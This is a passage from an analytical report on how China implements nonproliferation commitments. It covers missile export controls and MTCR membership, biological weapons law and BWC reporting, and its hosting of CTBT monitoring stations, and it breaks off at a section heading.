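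When a reporter asked why China had not banned some exports outright, Liu answered that the MTCR itself is "a control regime, not a prohibition regime". This is mostly right, though the MTCR's Guidelines prohibit exporting factories for Category I missiles, and their presumption of denial makes the sale of a complete missile a rare exception.

Liu said that every relevant export from 22 August onwards would need a licence, whatever the date of the contract. This formally closed the loophole for old contracts, but the government could still license those exports, and Liu did not say that it would refuse.

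The Arms Control Association found that the largest gap was in how officials judged applications. Officials took a very narrow view of which dual-use technologies had military uses, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran. The law also did not regulate brokers, who arrange sales without exporting anything themselves, and gave customs officers no clear power over sensitive goods passing through China. The catch-all also had an uncertain legal basis, because under a 2004 law on administration, suspicion alone was not enough to block an export.

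### The failed application

Poland's ambassador, who chaired the MTCR in 2002–03, invited China to take part, and China applied in 2004. The MTCR admits members by consensus. In Seoul that October, members could not agree on China's bid, and in Madrid in September 2005 they decided not to consider it. US and British officials told the Arms Control Association that they still doubted China's implementation of its pledges. Russia and Britain gave China more credit for progress than the United States did, but all the members thought China had more to do.

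The United States had other reasons for caution. Critics of Chinese membership argued that it would shield China from some US sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it obstruct decisions. They also feared that members would relax their own controls on missile technology exports to China. Yet in 1998 White House staff proposed supporting China's membership in return for effective export controls, according to a memo that appeared in the American press.

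China has remained outside the MTCR. Huang reports that Chinese officials were frustrated that the group had not returned their goodwill, and that this made them reluctant to apply to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and related dual-use goods. The MTCR's members had a case against admitting China, since a group that decides by consensus is hard to run when one member's commitment is in doubt. But their refusal meant that China had no say in revising the MTCR's list, even though it had copied most of it.

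### What happened to the rules in 2024

The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use* (2024) annulled the missile regulations on 1 December 2024. China still controls exports of missile-related dual-use goods, but now under that general regulation instead of a separate missile one. Part I of the old list moved to the military products export list, though arms export rules had already governed those items since 2002.

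### Does a law bind better than a pledge?

Supporters of turning political pledges into national law can argue that a law is more precise than a pledge, binds companies as well as the government, can outlast the bargain that produced it, and changes what a country exports. The missile case supports some of these claims much better than others.

The regulation made China's pledge more precise. Before 2002, American officials could not give a consistent account of whether China had promised to control missile components. Afterwards, an exporter or customs officer could look up a part in a published list. But the list did not settle how Chinese officials would judge a buyer's purpose, which critics considered the biggest problem.

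The regulations also bound companies directly, which the pledges had not. But a licensing rule does little to restrain a government that wants a sale to go ahead. When the United States imposed sanctions over the M-11 in 1993, its main target was part of the Chinese state, the Ministry of Aerospace Industry. Under the 2002 regulations, the State Council and the Central Military Commission could still have legally approved the same deal, even though it would have broken China's pledge.

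Woodrow, a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, argued in *Beijing's Missile Controls* that because every missile-related export now needed state approval, every such export was by definition an act of the Chinese state. This goes too far, since a company that exports without a licence is breaking Chinese law. But the regulations did make it harder for the government to deny responsibility for a sale. Other governments could now ask whether it had licensed the export and, if not, what it had done to the exporter.

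The best evidence that the law mattered is that China kept it without getting what it had sought in return. China had often treated missile restraint as something to trade. In July 2000, for example, it reportedly warned that it would keep spreading missile technology if the United States supplied missile defences to Taiwan. The 2002 regulations contained no such condition. China never regained the satellite launches or gained entry to the MTCR, and American arms sales to Taiwan continued, but it kept the regulations for 22 years and then replaced them with a broader system. It could still have relaxed its licensing in private, since as of 2005 it did not publish how many applications it approved or refused.

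The evidence that the law changed China's exports is much weaker. Iran Watch, a research project on Iran's weapons programmes, reports that China's major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after the commitments it began making in the mid-1990s. If so, the most important change came before the regulations and was mostly due to the pledges or the pressure behind them.

The regulations could make more difference to the trade in parts and materials, which involved many more companies, but that trade continued. In 2023 the U.S. State Department found that China had failed to adhere to its November 2000 pledge, because Chinese entities were still supplying MTCR-controlled items to missile programmes of concern. The department had raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022, most of which remained unresolved. The published finding does not show whether the Chinese government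 had approved these sales or failed to stop them. It also cannot show how much larger the trade would have been without the regulations.

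## Outlawing biological weapons without international inspection

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) must stop anyone on their territory from making biological weapons, but no international inspectors check whether they comply. China joined the treaty in 1984. Its government published export rules for biological goods in 2002, and its legislature first banned biological weapons by name in the Biosecurity Law of 2020.

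### A ban that depends on purpose

The BWC bans germs and toxins when a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it, cannot justify their type or amount, but it has no list of forbidden organisms. A vaccine company may therefore grow a dangerous bacterium that a weapons maker is forbidden to grow, and both could use the same equipment. Chemical inspectors can check the amount of a listed chemical at a plant against the plant's records. Measuring quantities is less useful in biology, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample.

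To carry out a ban on biological weapons, a government has to do more than pass a law against them. It has to know which laboratories hold dangerous organisms, keep those organisms from thieves and terrorists, control exports and be able to investigate suspicious work. The BWC lets each member decide how to do this and, unlike the CWC, does not expressly require criminal penalties or a national authority. China's contact point for the BWC is its foreign ministry.

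BWC members spent years negotiating an inspection system. In 2000 China said the treaty needed one, but in 2001 it joined Iran, Cuba and Pakistan in objecting that the draft text promoted discriminatory export controls, according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*. The United States rejected the draft outright that July, and the talks collapsed. China has since renewed its call for verification, most recently in a working paper described in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This support has not yet required China to accept inspections, because the treaty still has no inspection system.

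### The export regulations of 2002

The State Council issued the biological export regulations on 14 October 2002. Similar rules for chemical exports followed on 18 October, during a visit by two senior US officials and a week before China's president met George W. Bush in Texas, according to Arms Control Today's *China Issues Chem-Bio Export Control Laws* (2002).

The *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control* (Equipo Nizkor, 2002) cover gifts, exchanges, exhibitions, technical help and services as well as sales. A professor who mailed a culture on the control list to a foreign colleague needed a licence, just as a company did.

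Much of the system matched the missile regulations of that August, including registration with the trade ministry, the application documents, the recipient's promises about end use and resale, temporary controls on unlisted items, and the criminal charges for unlicensed exports. The recipient of biological goods also had to promise not to use them for weapons. In its *Statement on National Implementation Measures* (2003), China told BWC members that exporters also had to supply a government guarantee. The biological regulations do not mention one, though they let the ministry ask for extra documents.

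The ministry had 15 working days to decide on items in Part I of the control list and 45 for the more sensitive ones in Part II. It could consult the foreign, health and agriculture ministries. The most important cases went only to the State Council, whereas under the missile rules they also went to the Central Military Commission.

Article 16 was stricter than an ordinary catch-all control, which only requires a licence. It banned any export, listed or not, if the exporter knew or should have known that the recipient would use it "directly" for biological weapons. The word "directly" narrowed the rule, as it did in the missile regulations.

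In cases too minor for prosecution, the ministry could confiscate an exporter's illegal income, fine the exporter 50,000 to 250,000 yuan (about US$6,000 to US$30,000 at the time), and take away its right to trade abroad. Large companies had more to fear from losing that right than from the fine, which, unlike fines under the missile rules, did not grow with the size of the deal.

The controls on technology did not apply to knowledge in the public domain or to basic research, which the annex defined as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Whether an exporter needed a licence could therefore depend on how it described its own aims. The general dual-use regulation replaced these regulations in December 2024.

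### Copying the Australia Group's list

The Australia Group has 42 member countries and the European Union, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). China strongly opposed the group until the late 1990s, then adopted most of the group's biological control list. In 2003 China said its own list covered 79 pathogens, 17 toxins and seven categories of equipment.

NTI says that China's 2002 list fully mirrored the Australia Group's, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *International Export Control Observer* (2006) notes that the Chinese list left out two toxins. The omission made little difference, because China already controlled both under its chemical rules.

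China revised the list in July 2006. By the center's count, it added 14 items and moved 11 pathogens from Part I to Part II, which tripled the time officials had to review exports of those pathogens. Most of the changes followed decisions by the Australia Group. China also added the SARS virus, which was not on the group's list, after a 2003 outbreak in which most cases were in China.

China was slow to revise its list. It took three years to match a decision that the Australia Group made in June 2003, reported in Yang's *Australia Group Adds 14 Pathogens to Control List*. The July 2006 list was still current in November 2024, according to Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024). The Australia Group kept changing its lists, and its current *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* dates from March 2026. China could cover new dangers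 through Article 16 or temporary controls, but only if an exporter or official noticed them. A close match in 2006 is therefore poor evidence that the lists still matched in 2020.

Chinese officials met the group at least five times between 2004 and 2011 and expressed interest in joining. China could copy the list without being a member, but it could not get all the information that members share. For example, members tell one another which sales they have refused, so an official in Beijing may not know that several of them have turned down a buyer.

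### What was illegal before 2021

China's foreign ministry traces the criminal ban to the December 2001 amendment that also covers toxic chemicals. The amendment punishes people who illegally make, trade, transport, store or release infectious disease pathogens. It came 17 years after China joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Earlier laws on epidemics, quarantine and veterinary medicines served public health and farming.

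China then added more controls on laboratories. One set of regulations sorted microorganisms into four groups by danger, and a 2006 list set the laboratory safety level for each human pathogen, according to a 2026 report that a fellow based in China wrote for Asia CHS, a health security centre. Zhou writes in *Biosafety Law* that research safety rested mainly on measures the science ministry issued in 2017.

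Secretly growing a deadly human virus was therefore already a crime. The law was less clear about someone who was still designing a weapon or who worked with a crop disease. The BWC covers both, but the law's phrase "infectious disease pathogens" fits crop diseases poorly.

The widest gap in Chinese law was that no general rule barred laboratories that legally held dangerous organisms from keeping them for a hostile purpose. The BWC still bound China as a state, so this gap was a failure to implement the treaty fully and does not show that China broke the ban on weapons.

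### The Biosecurity Law

The Standing Committee adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. Drafting had begun in 2019, and the COVID-19 pandemic sped it up. Weapons take up one chapter of the law, which also covers epidemics, genetic resources, invasive species and drug-resistant microbes. LexisNexis' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) shows that the legislature amended the law in April 2024, together with laws on farm technology and the protection of minors. The changes reflected a reorganisation of the ministries.

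Article 61 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in China Daily's translation, forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use biological weapons, or to incite, fund or help others to develop or acquire them. Article 85 defines these weapons much as the BWC does, by type, quantity and lack of peaceful justification. The ban therefore applies to design work and to laboratories that hold pathogens legally. NTI reports that when China joined the BWC, it said the treaty would stop binding it towards enemies that did not observe it, but the ban in Article 61 is unconditional.

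Article 62 requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for biological weapons or terrorism. These lists are for domestic supervision as well as export control. Other articles require lists of research risks and of equipment and materials that buyers must register.

The rules on laboratories are more specific. No private individual may set up a pathogen laboratory or buy the listed equipment and materials. Institutions must work at the safety level that each pathogen requires, and they need approval from provincial or higher authorities to experiment on the most dangerous ones. The director must approve everyone who enters a high-level laboratory, and the police help supervise its security.

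Officials from the county level up may enter premises, question staff, copy records, seal sites and seize equipment. International inspectors would need many of these powers, but under the BWC only China's own officials have them.

Penalties vary widely. An institution that does research the state has prohibited faces a fine of one to ten million yuan (about US$150,000 to US$1.5 million in 2021), or more if it made large profits. The people responsible can lose the right to work in the field for ten years or for life. Running a dangerous experiment without approval brings only a warning and an order to stop the work and destroy or hand over the pathogens. If the experiment spreads disease or causes other serious harm, those responsible lose their jobs.

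The law sets no criminal penalty for breaking Article 61 and leaves crimes to the Criminal Law. In December 2020 the legislature added offences to the Criminal Law covering human genetic material, gene-edited embryos and invasive species, but none covering biological weapons. The ban became wider in 2021, but prosecutors still have to rely mainly on the pathogen offence of 2001, which was not widened.

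### A vaccine study that could also help a weapons maker

Several Chinese rules would apply if a civilian institute in China wanted to find out whether a dangerous virus could change so that an existing vaccine no longer worked. The results could help improve the vaccine, but they could also help someone defeat it.

| Question | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is the research? | Biosecurity Law, Articles 36–38 | The institute identifies the risk class, using standards from the science, health and agriculture ministries; medium- and high-risk work needs approval or filing |
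| May this laboratory handle the virus? | Articles 45–46 | Health or agriculture department, provincial or higher |
| Could the project affect national security? | Article 20 | "Relevant departments" of the State Council |
| May the institute send samples or technology abroad? | 2002 export regulations; since December 2024, the general dual-use regulation | Ministry of Commerce, often with other ministries |
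| Is this weapons work? | Article 61 | The law names no office |

Health officials would mainly ask whether the virus could escape, and trade officials would ask about the foreign recipient. Neither group is responsible for judging why the institute wants to do the work, so a well-run laboratory could pass the safety checks even if its purpose were hostile.

The study would probably be lawful, since vaccine research is a preventive purpose. Officials would have better grounds for suspicion if the institute grew far more virus than the study needed or hid part of the work from its own safety reviewers. Under Article 20 they could then order a security review, and the police or state security ministry could investigate. But the article sets no trigger or standard for these reviews.

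A military institute doing the same study would be outside much of this system. Article 87 leaves the armed forces' biosecurity activities to the Central Military Commission, which sets separate rules that must follow the law's principles. The military would therefore judge the purpose of its own research. This is the hardest part of the problem, because defence against biological weapons is lawful and often requires studying how an attack might work. Other countries' armed forces do such research too, and without international inspections outsiders have little way to check what it is for.

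### Breadth, overlapping agencies and national security

In *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law*, Sally Huang compares the law to an American government strategy, a statement of broad principles that later rules must fill in. She criticises its vague wording, its undefined lists and its failure to specify which crimes apply. She also says that its only penalties are fines, but it provides for bans on working in the field, dismissal and the loss of permits as well.

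Defenders of the Biosecurity Law can reply that China needed a framework. Nearly a hundred earlier laws and regulations covered parts of the subject, and *Significance of and outlook for the Biosecurity Law* (Liang, Huang and colleagues) calls this law the first comprehensive one. A framework also lets ministries update technical lists without going back to the legislature, which answers the complaint about broad wording only if the ministries issue those lists. Covington's *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020) found that they had not yet published the catalogue of research risks, which was unsurprising two months after the law passed. Yet in 2026 Asia CHS was still citing draft regulations as its evidence of government attention to dual-use research.

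Many agencies share the work. The science, health and agriculture ministries divide responsibility for research and laboratories, while the commerce ministry and customs handle exports. The law puts a coordination mechanism above them that includes the foreign ministry and military bodies. The foreign ministry describes an inter-agency mechanism for the BWC with a similar but longer list of members. Asia CHS accepts that responsibilities can overlap, including for oversight of dual-use research, but regards this as normal in a growing system and common in countries with large biotechnology sectors. The comparison is fair, but it does not help an official decide whether a suspicious project is their responsibility.

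The law lists national security first among its purposes and puts the Communist Party in the lead. The central leading body for national security, which Asia CHS identifies as the National Security Commission, headed by the president, is responsible for strategy. One argument for this arrangement is that a body at that level can settle disputes between ministries and act quickly in an emergency. Preventing the theft of pathogens is also a security task.

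The law also reduces openness. Article 86 applies state secrecy rules to some biosecurity information, and Article 17 forbids spreading false information on the subject. Early in the pandemic, the authorities reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, for warning others about the new virus. Sally Huang welcomes the right the law gives everyone to report dangers to the government, but she points out that it offers no specific protection to those who do. This lack of protection matters more under the BWC than under a treaty with inspectors, because a laboratory worker may be the only person able to reveal the real purpose of the research.

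## What China reports about itself, and voluntary codes for scientists

Because the BWC has no inspectors, its members depend heavily on what each government reports about its own laboratories. China has filed such a report every year for more than three decades. The United States, which can read the reports as a fellow member, maintains that they leave out a past weapons programme and some current military research.

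### Self-reports and the BWC forms

In a self-report, a government describes its own activities, and no outsider has a right to check what it says. The BWC's confidence-building measures (CBMs) are self-reports, and submitting them is only a political commitment. OPCW inspectors can check China's chemical declarations at the plants, so those declarations are not self-reports.

BWC members set up the exchange in 1987, expanded it in 1991 and simplified it in 2011, when they dropped Form D. The remaining forms are A, B, C, E, F and G. Reports are due by 15 April each year.

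| Form | What the government reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment, or the next level down if it has none |
| A, part 2 | Research on defence against biological weapons, with its aims, funding and sites |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Its policy on publishing biological research |
| E | Laws and regulations that carry out the treaty |
| F | Offensive and defensive research programmes since 1946 |
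| G | Factories that make vaccines for people |

A government with no changes to report can tick a box marked "nothing new to declare". A small UN office collects the reports and passes them to other members without checking them.

### China's record

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the U.S. State Department agree that China has reported every year since 1989 (some earlier Chinese accounts say 1988), for a total of 36 reports by 2024. Many other governments report much less often. In 2024, after several years of rising numbers, a little over 110 members, about three-fifths of the total, filed reports.

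According to the ministry, China's reports mainly cover disease outbreaks, its highest-level laboratories, legislation, biological defence research, publications and vaccine factories. That list matches every form except Form F, which covers past programmes. The list ends in "etc.", so the omission proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the American complaint.

Each government decides whether the public can read its report. The United States has published its own since 2010, while China has generally shared its reports only with other members. So outside researchers cannot easily check China's claim that it has reported faithfully or the American claim that it has not.

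### The American finding

The State Department's April 2025 compliance report found that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", including research on toxins "for potential military purposes". It found that this "raises concerns regarding its compliance with Article I", the BWC's ban on biological weapons. It also found that the United States "does not have sufficient information to determine" whether China has eliminated its "assessed historical biological warfare program", as Article II requires.

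Both are compliance concerns, the department's weaker category. In the same report it found Russia and North Korea "in violation" of the treaty.

The department believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and "reportedly" made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. It names two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, and says China has never identified them or acknowledged any offensive programme in its reports. It says the reports also omit research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions, some of it military. The department first raised marine toxins in its 2024 edition, according to The Washington Times.

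China joined the BWC in November 1984, so a programme that lasted until the late 1980s would have broken the treaty for several years, although the department does not go as far as concluding this. The department also writes that production at the two sites came before China signed the treaty "in 1972". The treaty opened for signature that year, but China did not sign it then, and the same report elsewhere gives the correct year for China's membership.

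Failing to report an old programme would break a political commitment but not the treaty itself. The Washington Times (2022) blurred this distinction by writing that the BWC requires China to disclose past weapons work. The omission of marine toxins is harder to judge, because Form A covers defence research. If China classes the work as medicine, it could argue that the form does not apply, but that would be a weak excuse if the military is funding the research to protect soldiers or attack an enemy.

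The department has published very little evidence. The unclassified report contains no documents, witnesses or photographs to support the claims about Beijing and Lingbao, and it does not identify the institutes that study marine toxins. Some information is kept for secret annexes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made a similar complaint about the 2020 edition as a whole. Readers have reason to want more than an assurance, since American claims about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003 proved wrong. In the department's favour, it has raised questions about China's compliance since 1993, under presidents of both parties, and in 2011 it withdrew its doubts about China's declaration of its old chemical programme.

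Chinese officials have long maintained that China never developed biological weapons. The foreign ministry's 2025 account of the BWC says more generally that China has always carried out all its obligations "in an earnest manner", and does not mention the two sites or the toxin research. In 2020 Chinese officials missed a video meeting on the American concerns, citing technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021), which drew on that year's compliance report. They refused another meeting the following year.

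US law requires a compliance report every year, but the April 2025 edition appears to be the latest that the department has published.

### What regular filing can show

Two countries could each have one high-containment laboratory, two vaccine factories and a small military project on protecting soldiers from anthrax, while one of them also makes anthrax weapons at a secret base.

The truthful government and the untruthful one both list their laboratory, factories and army project, and both answer "no" on Form F. The untruthful government has no reason to stay silent, because a missing report would attract attention and a complete-looking one takes little effort. If an analyst initially thought each country had a one-in-ten chance of having a secret programme, thirty punctual reports from each should barely change that estimate.

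The forms can identify countries that ended a weapons programme and truthfully report it. Britain and the United States have both acknowledged such programmes. But a "no" on Form F can come either from a government that never had a programme or from one that is hiding it.

The State Department's own assessments of four countries show how loosely filing and suspicion are connected:

| Country | Reports filed | US finding in 2025 |
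|---|---|---|
| China | Every year since 1989 | Compliance concerns |
| Russia | Every year, with "nothing new to declare" on defence research | Violation; has an offensive programme |
| Iran | Two since 2011, both incomplete | Compliance concerns |
| North Korea | One, in 1990, with nothing to report | Violation; has an offensive programme |

These are one government's judgements, and the department bases them partly on the reports. The Soviet case is less open to dispute. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange in the late 1980s while running a huge offensive programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

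China's record of filing each year is still evidence that its officials can collect information from the health, agriculture, science and defence authorities and agree on what to send abroad. Many governments cannot manage this. The reports also give other governments statements to compare with scientific papers, satellite images or defectors' accounts. If a Chinese military institute published a paper on a toxin that the reports never mentioned, another member could ask why, but it could not demand to see the laboratory.

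### The Tianjin guidelines

China has put more public effort into a voluntary code for scientists than into explaining its reports. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists grew out of a paper that China and Pakistan submitted to BWC members in 2016. A centre at Tianjin University drafted the paper, according to *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies.

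In 2021 the Tianjin centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the partnership turned that paper into the current guidelines. They worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the partnership's *IAP Endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The Johns Hopkins center held two meetings with experts from 16 countries, and the partnership endorsed the guidelines on 8 July.

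China's UN ambassador sent the text to the General Assembly that September. As set out by Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, the ten guidelines are:

1. Ethical standards: use biology for peaceful purposes.
2. Laws and norms: know and obey the rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. Responsible conduct: guard against misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment.
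4. Research participants: protect the welfare of human and animal subjects.
5. Research management: look for security risks at every stage of a project.
6. Education: train scientists regularly in law and ethics.
7. Publication: weigh the benefits of releasing findings against the risk of misuse.
8. Public engagement: explain both benefits and dangers.
9. Institutions: monitor research and keep facilities from harmful use.
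10. International cooperation: share good practice and help others respond to threats.

The guidelines use the word "should" throughout and carry no penalties. A university could use them to write a training course or require a security review before an experiment. They are less useful to a scientist who suspects that a colleague is working on a weapon, because none of the ten sets out whom to tell or how to protect a scientist who reports a colleague.

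The InterAcademy Partnership and an international union of biochemists have sent the guidelines to their members, and the World Health Organization included them in its guidance on responsible research, but there is little evidence yet of how many laboratories, in China or elsewhere, have changed what they do. The partnership hopes the guidelines will follow the example of the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, which the OPCW commissioned in 2015 and professional associations later used in training. The OPCW's backing helped the Hague guidelines spread, which is one reason the Tianjin group wanted similar support from BWC members.

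At the treaty's review conference in 2022, the United States favoured endorsing the guidelines, but the conference ended without endorsing them. In December 2025 the United States refused to endorse them unless the text also mentioned other guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of a series of daily reports on BWC meetings. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference to them. By then the draft only "acknowledged" the guidelines, and China said it could not accept anything weaker.

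American scientists had helped write the guidelines and American diplomats had once supported them, so the change probably had more to do with politics than with their content. The code is also limited evidence about China, because promoting it brought China diplomatic credit and required no access to Chinese laboratories.

### The argument over verification

The draft protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have been legally binding, with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk.

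The first objection is partly right, because a laboratory can destroy a small culture quickly, and inspectors who find nothing may give false reassurance. But governments still have no way to ask for access to a site such as Lingbao, and the draft would have given them one. Even an imperfect inspection would make a secret programme riskier to run.

Successive American governments declined to revive the protocol. In 2022 the United States joined a consensus to set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, whose mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. But American diplomats in Geneva have questioned references to legally binding measures. In February 2026 they also proposed that future talks on verification cover only Articles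 I and II, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many other delegations objected. Some also want to verify compliance with Article X, which promises members access to biological technology for peaceful purposes. That would include examining whether richer countries are wrongly refusing exports.

China, by contrast, supports a binding system. In a working paper for the group, it called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust, and urged members to prepare to restart negotiations. Supporters of this position can point out that China already admits chemical inspectors, so foreign inspection is not new to it. Sceptics can answer that China's support has not yet been tested, and that China too objected to parts of the 2001 draft.

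Without waiting for a treaty, China could make its position more convincing by publishing its yearly reports, answering the questions about Beijing and Lingbao, or inviting foreign experts to a military laboratory, as Germany did at its army's microbiology institute in Munich in 2016. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encouraged such voluntary steps but noted that they are no substitute for verification.

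The working group decides by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had settled the section on the yearly reports. CBW Events named two delegations, Iran and Russia, as objecting to the draft's general direction, and did not name China. The hardest remaining issue was trade restrictions, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also described export controls as deeply contested.

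The group's last scheduled session runs for five days from 7 December 2026. If the group succeeds, its recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. On verification, the delegates agree only that the conference should create another working group to discuss it. After that, countries would still have to negotiate any system that sent inspectors to a Chinese biological laboratory.

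## Hosting monitoring stations for a treaty not yet in force

China hosts part of a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions, although the treaty behind it has not taken effect and China has not ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) assigns China eleven monitoring stations and one laboratory. By August 2026, six of these twelve facilities had passed their final checks.

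### Four kinds of sensor

When it is complete, the International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four technologies:

- Seismic stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary) measure shock waves in the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations (11) detect sound waves in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations (60) detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
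- Radionuclide stations (80) collect radioactive particles and gases.

Only radionuclide stations can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The other stations show roughly where and when energy was released. If an underground test leaks no radioactive gas, analysts may have only seismic data.

A Preparatory Commission in Vienna runs the network. The signatories set it up in November 1996 to have the monitoring ready when the treaty takes effect, and it uses the name of its planned successor, the CTBTO. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its data centre receives raw data in near real time over satellite, mobile and land links, then sends the data and its own analysis to all signatories. Primary seismic stations transmit continuously, while auxiliary ones supply data on request.

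China's two primary seismic stations, each an array of nine instruments, send their data to Vienna through a subnetwork at China's National Data Centre in Beijing, according to the CTBTO's *Four more IMS stations certified in China* (2017). The stations add a digital signature to their data so that the CTBTO can detect any alteration. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a presentation from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, adds that switches report when someone opens an equipment vault, and that analysts compare each station's signals with the rest of the network. These measures make data hard to fake, but they cannot stop a host country from withholding it.

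A station counts as installed once its equipment is in place and testing can start. The CTBTO certifies it after checking that it meets the technical specifications and delivers data to Vienna on time. A local institution then operates the station under a contract with the CTBTO. A certified station has passed its tests but may not be sending data today.

### China's twelve facilities

The table gives each facility's status in August 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, and the Chinese operator, host or partner where the CTBTO has named one.

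| Facility | Location | Chinese body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radionuclide station | Lanzhou | Gansu province's disease control authority | Certified December 2016 |
| Radionuclide station | Guangzhou | Guangdong Environmental Radiation Monitoring Center | Certified September 2017 |
| Primary seismic station | Hailar | Institute of Geophysics, China Seismological Bureau | Certified November 2017 |
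| Primary seismic station | Lanzhou | Institute of Geophysics, China Seismological Bureau | Certified November 2017 |
| Radionuclide station | Beijing | Beijing Centre for Disease Prevention and Control | Certified December 2017 |
| Infrasound station | Kunming | | Certified 2025 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Kunming | Kunming Central Earthquake Station | Installed |
| Auxiliary seismic stations (three) | Baijiatuan, Sheshan, Xi'an | | Installed |
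| Infrasound station | Beijing | | Under construction |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Beijing | National Data Centre | Planned |

China was much quicker to build stations than to connect them. In 2013 ten of the eleven were operational, according to the CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*, but none was sending data to Vienna. That August Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, visited China, and the two sides agreed that the stations would start sending data. The CTBTO certified the first station in December 2016 and four more within a year.

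The sixth certificate came nearly eight years after the fifth, for the Kunming infrasound station, which China had installed by 2013. Zerbo's successor, Robert Floyd, handed it over in October 2025. On the same trip he attended a ceremony to start certifying the auxiliary stations in Shanghai and Xi'an, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). Ten months later the CTBTO still listed both stations as installed but not certified.

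By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities planned worldwide (91%), but only half of China's. Unfinished construction explains little of the gap, since most of the Chinese stations were built over a decade ago. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to share blast detection data with Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* reports that one analyst who had worked for the organisation thought China had been especially wary of sharing radionuclide data. If so, China changed its mind, because all three of its radionuclide stations were among its first five to be certified.

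The station operators the CTBTO has named are civilian bodies, mainly in public health, radiation monitoring and earthquake science. But the armed forces are also involved. Zerbo discussed the 2013 agreement with a senior defence official, and in 2016 he met General Feng Danyu of the Central Military Commission's equipment development department. Feng said the first certification showed the outside world "China's positive attitude toward the CTBT", according to the CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016).

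### Why the data are voluntary

The CTBT takes effect only when 44 listed states have all ratified it. Nine of them have not, including China, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature.

In September 2016 China and the other four recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). Even a state that has signed but not ratified the treaty must not defeat its purpose, so China's signature restrains it from testing, though it does not oblige China to send data. According to the CTBTO (2025), the network is to provide data to the treaty's members for verification "after entry into force". Until then a signatory has "no legal obligation to provide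 data to anybody", said the analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post.

China hosts the stations on a weaker legal basis than a treaty in force would provide. As a signatory, it belongs to the Preparatory Commission, which prepares the network, and Chinese institutions sign contracts with the CTBTO to test and operate individual stations. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host governments had also signed a facility agreement, which regulates maintenance and exempts equipment from taxes and customs duties. The CTBTO lists China's agreement as "to be concluded".

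Because the CTBT is not yet in force, China could leave its last stations unfinished, let a contract lapse or stop transmitting data without violating the treaty. An operator that stopped mid-contract might be in breach, but for a government that is far less serious than violating a treaty. China can also refuse inspectors at its test site, because on-site inspections begin only when the treaty takes effect. China has similar freedom over the civilian reactors it volunteers for safeguards.

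Like China, the United States has signed but never ratified the treaty, yet it has almost finished its stations, according to the CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*. Both countries have a practical reason to take part, since every signatory receives data from the whole network.

China ratified the chemical weapons treaty 16 months after issuing its first related regulations, whereas the preparatory stage for the test ban has lasted thirty years.

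### The interruption of 2018–19

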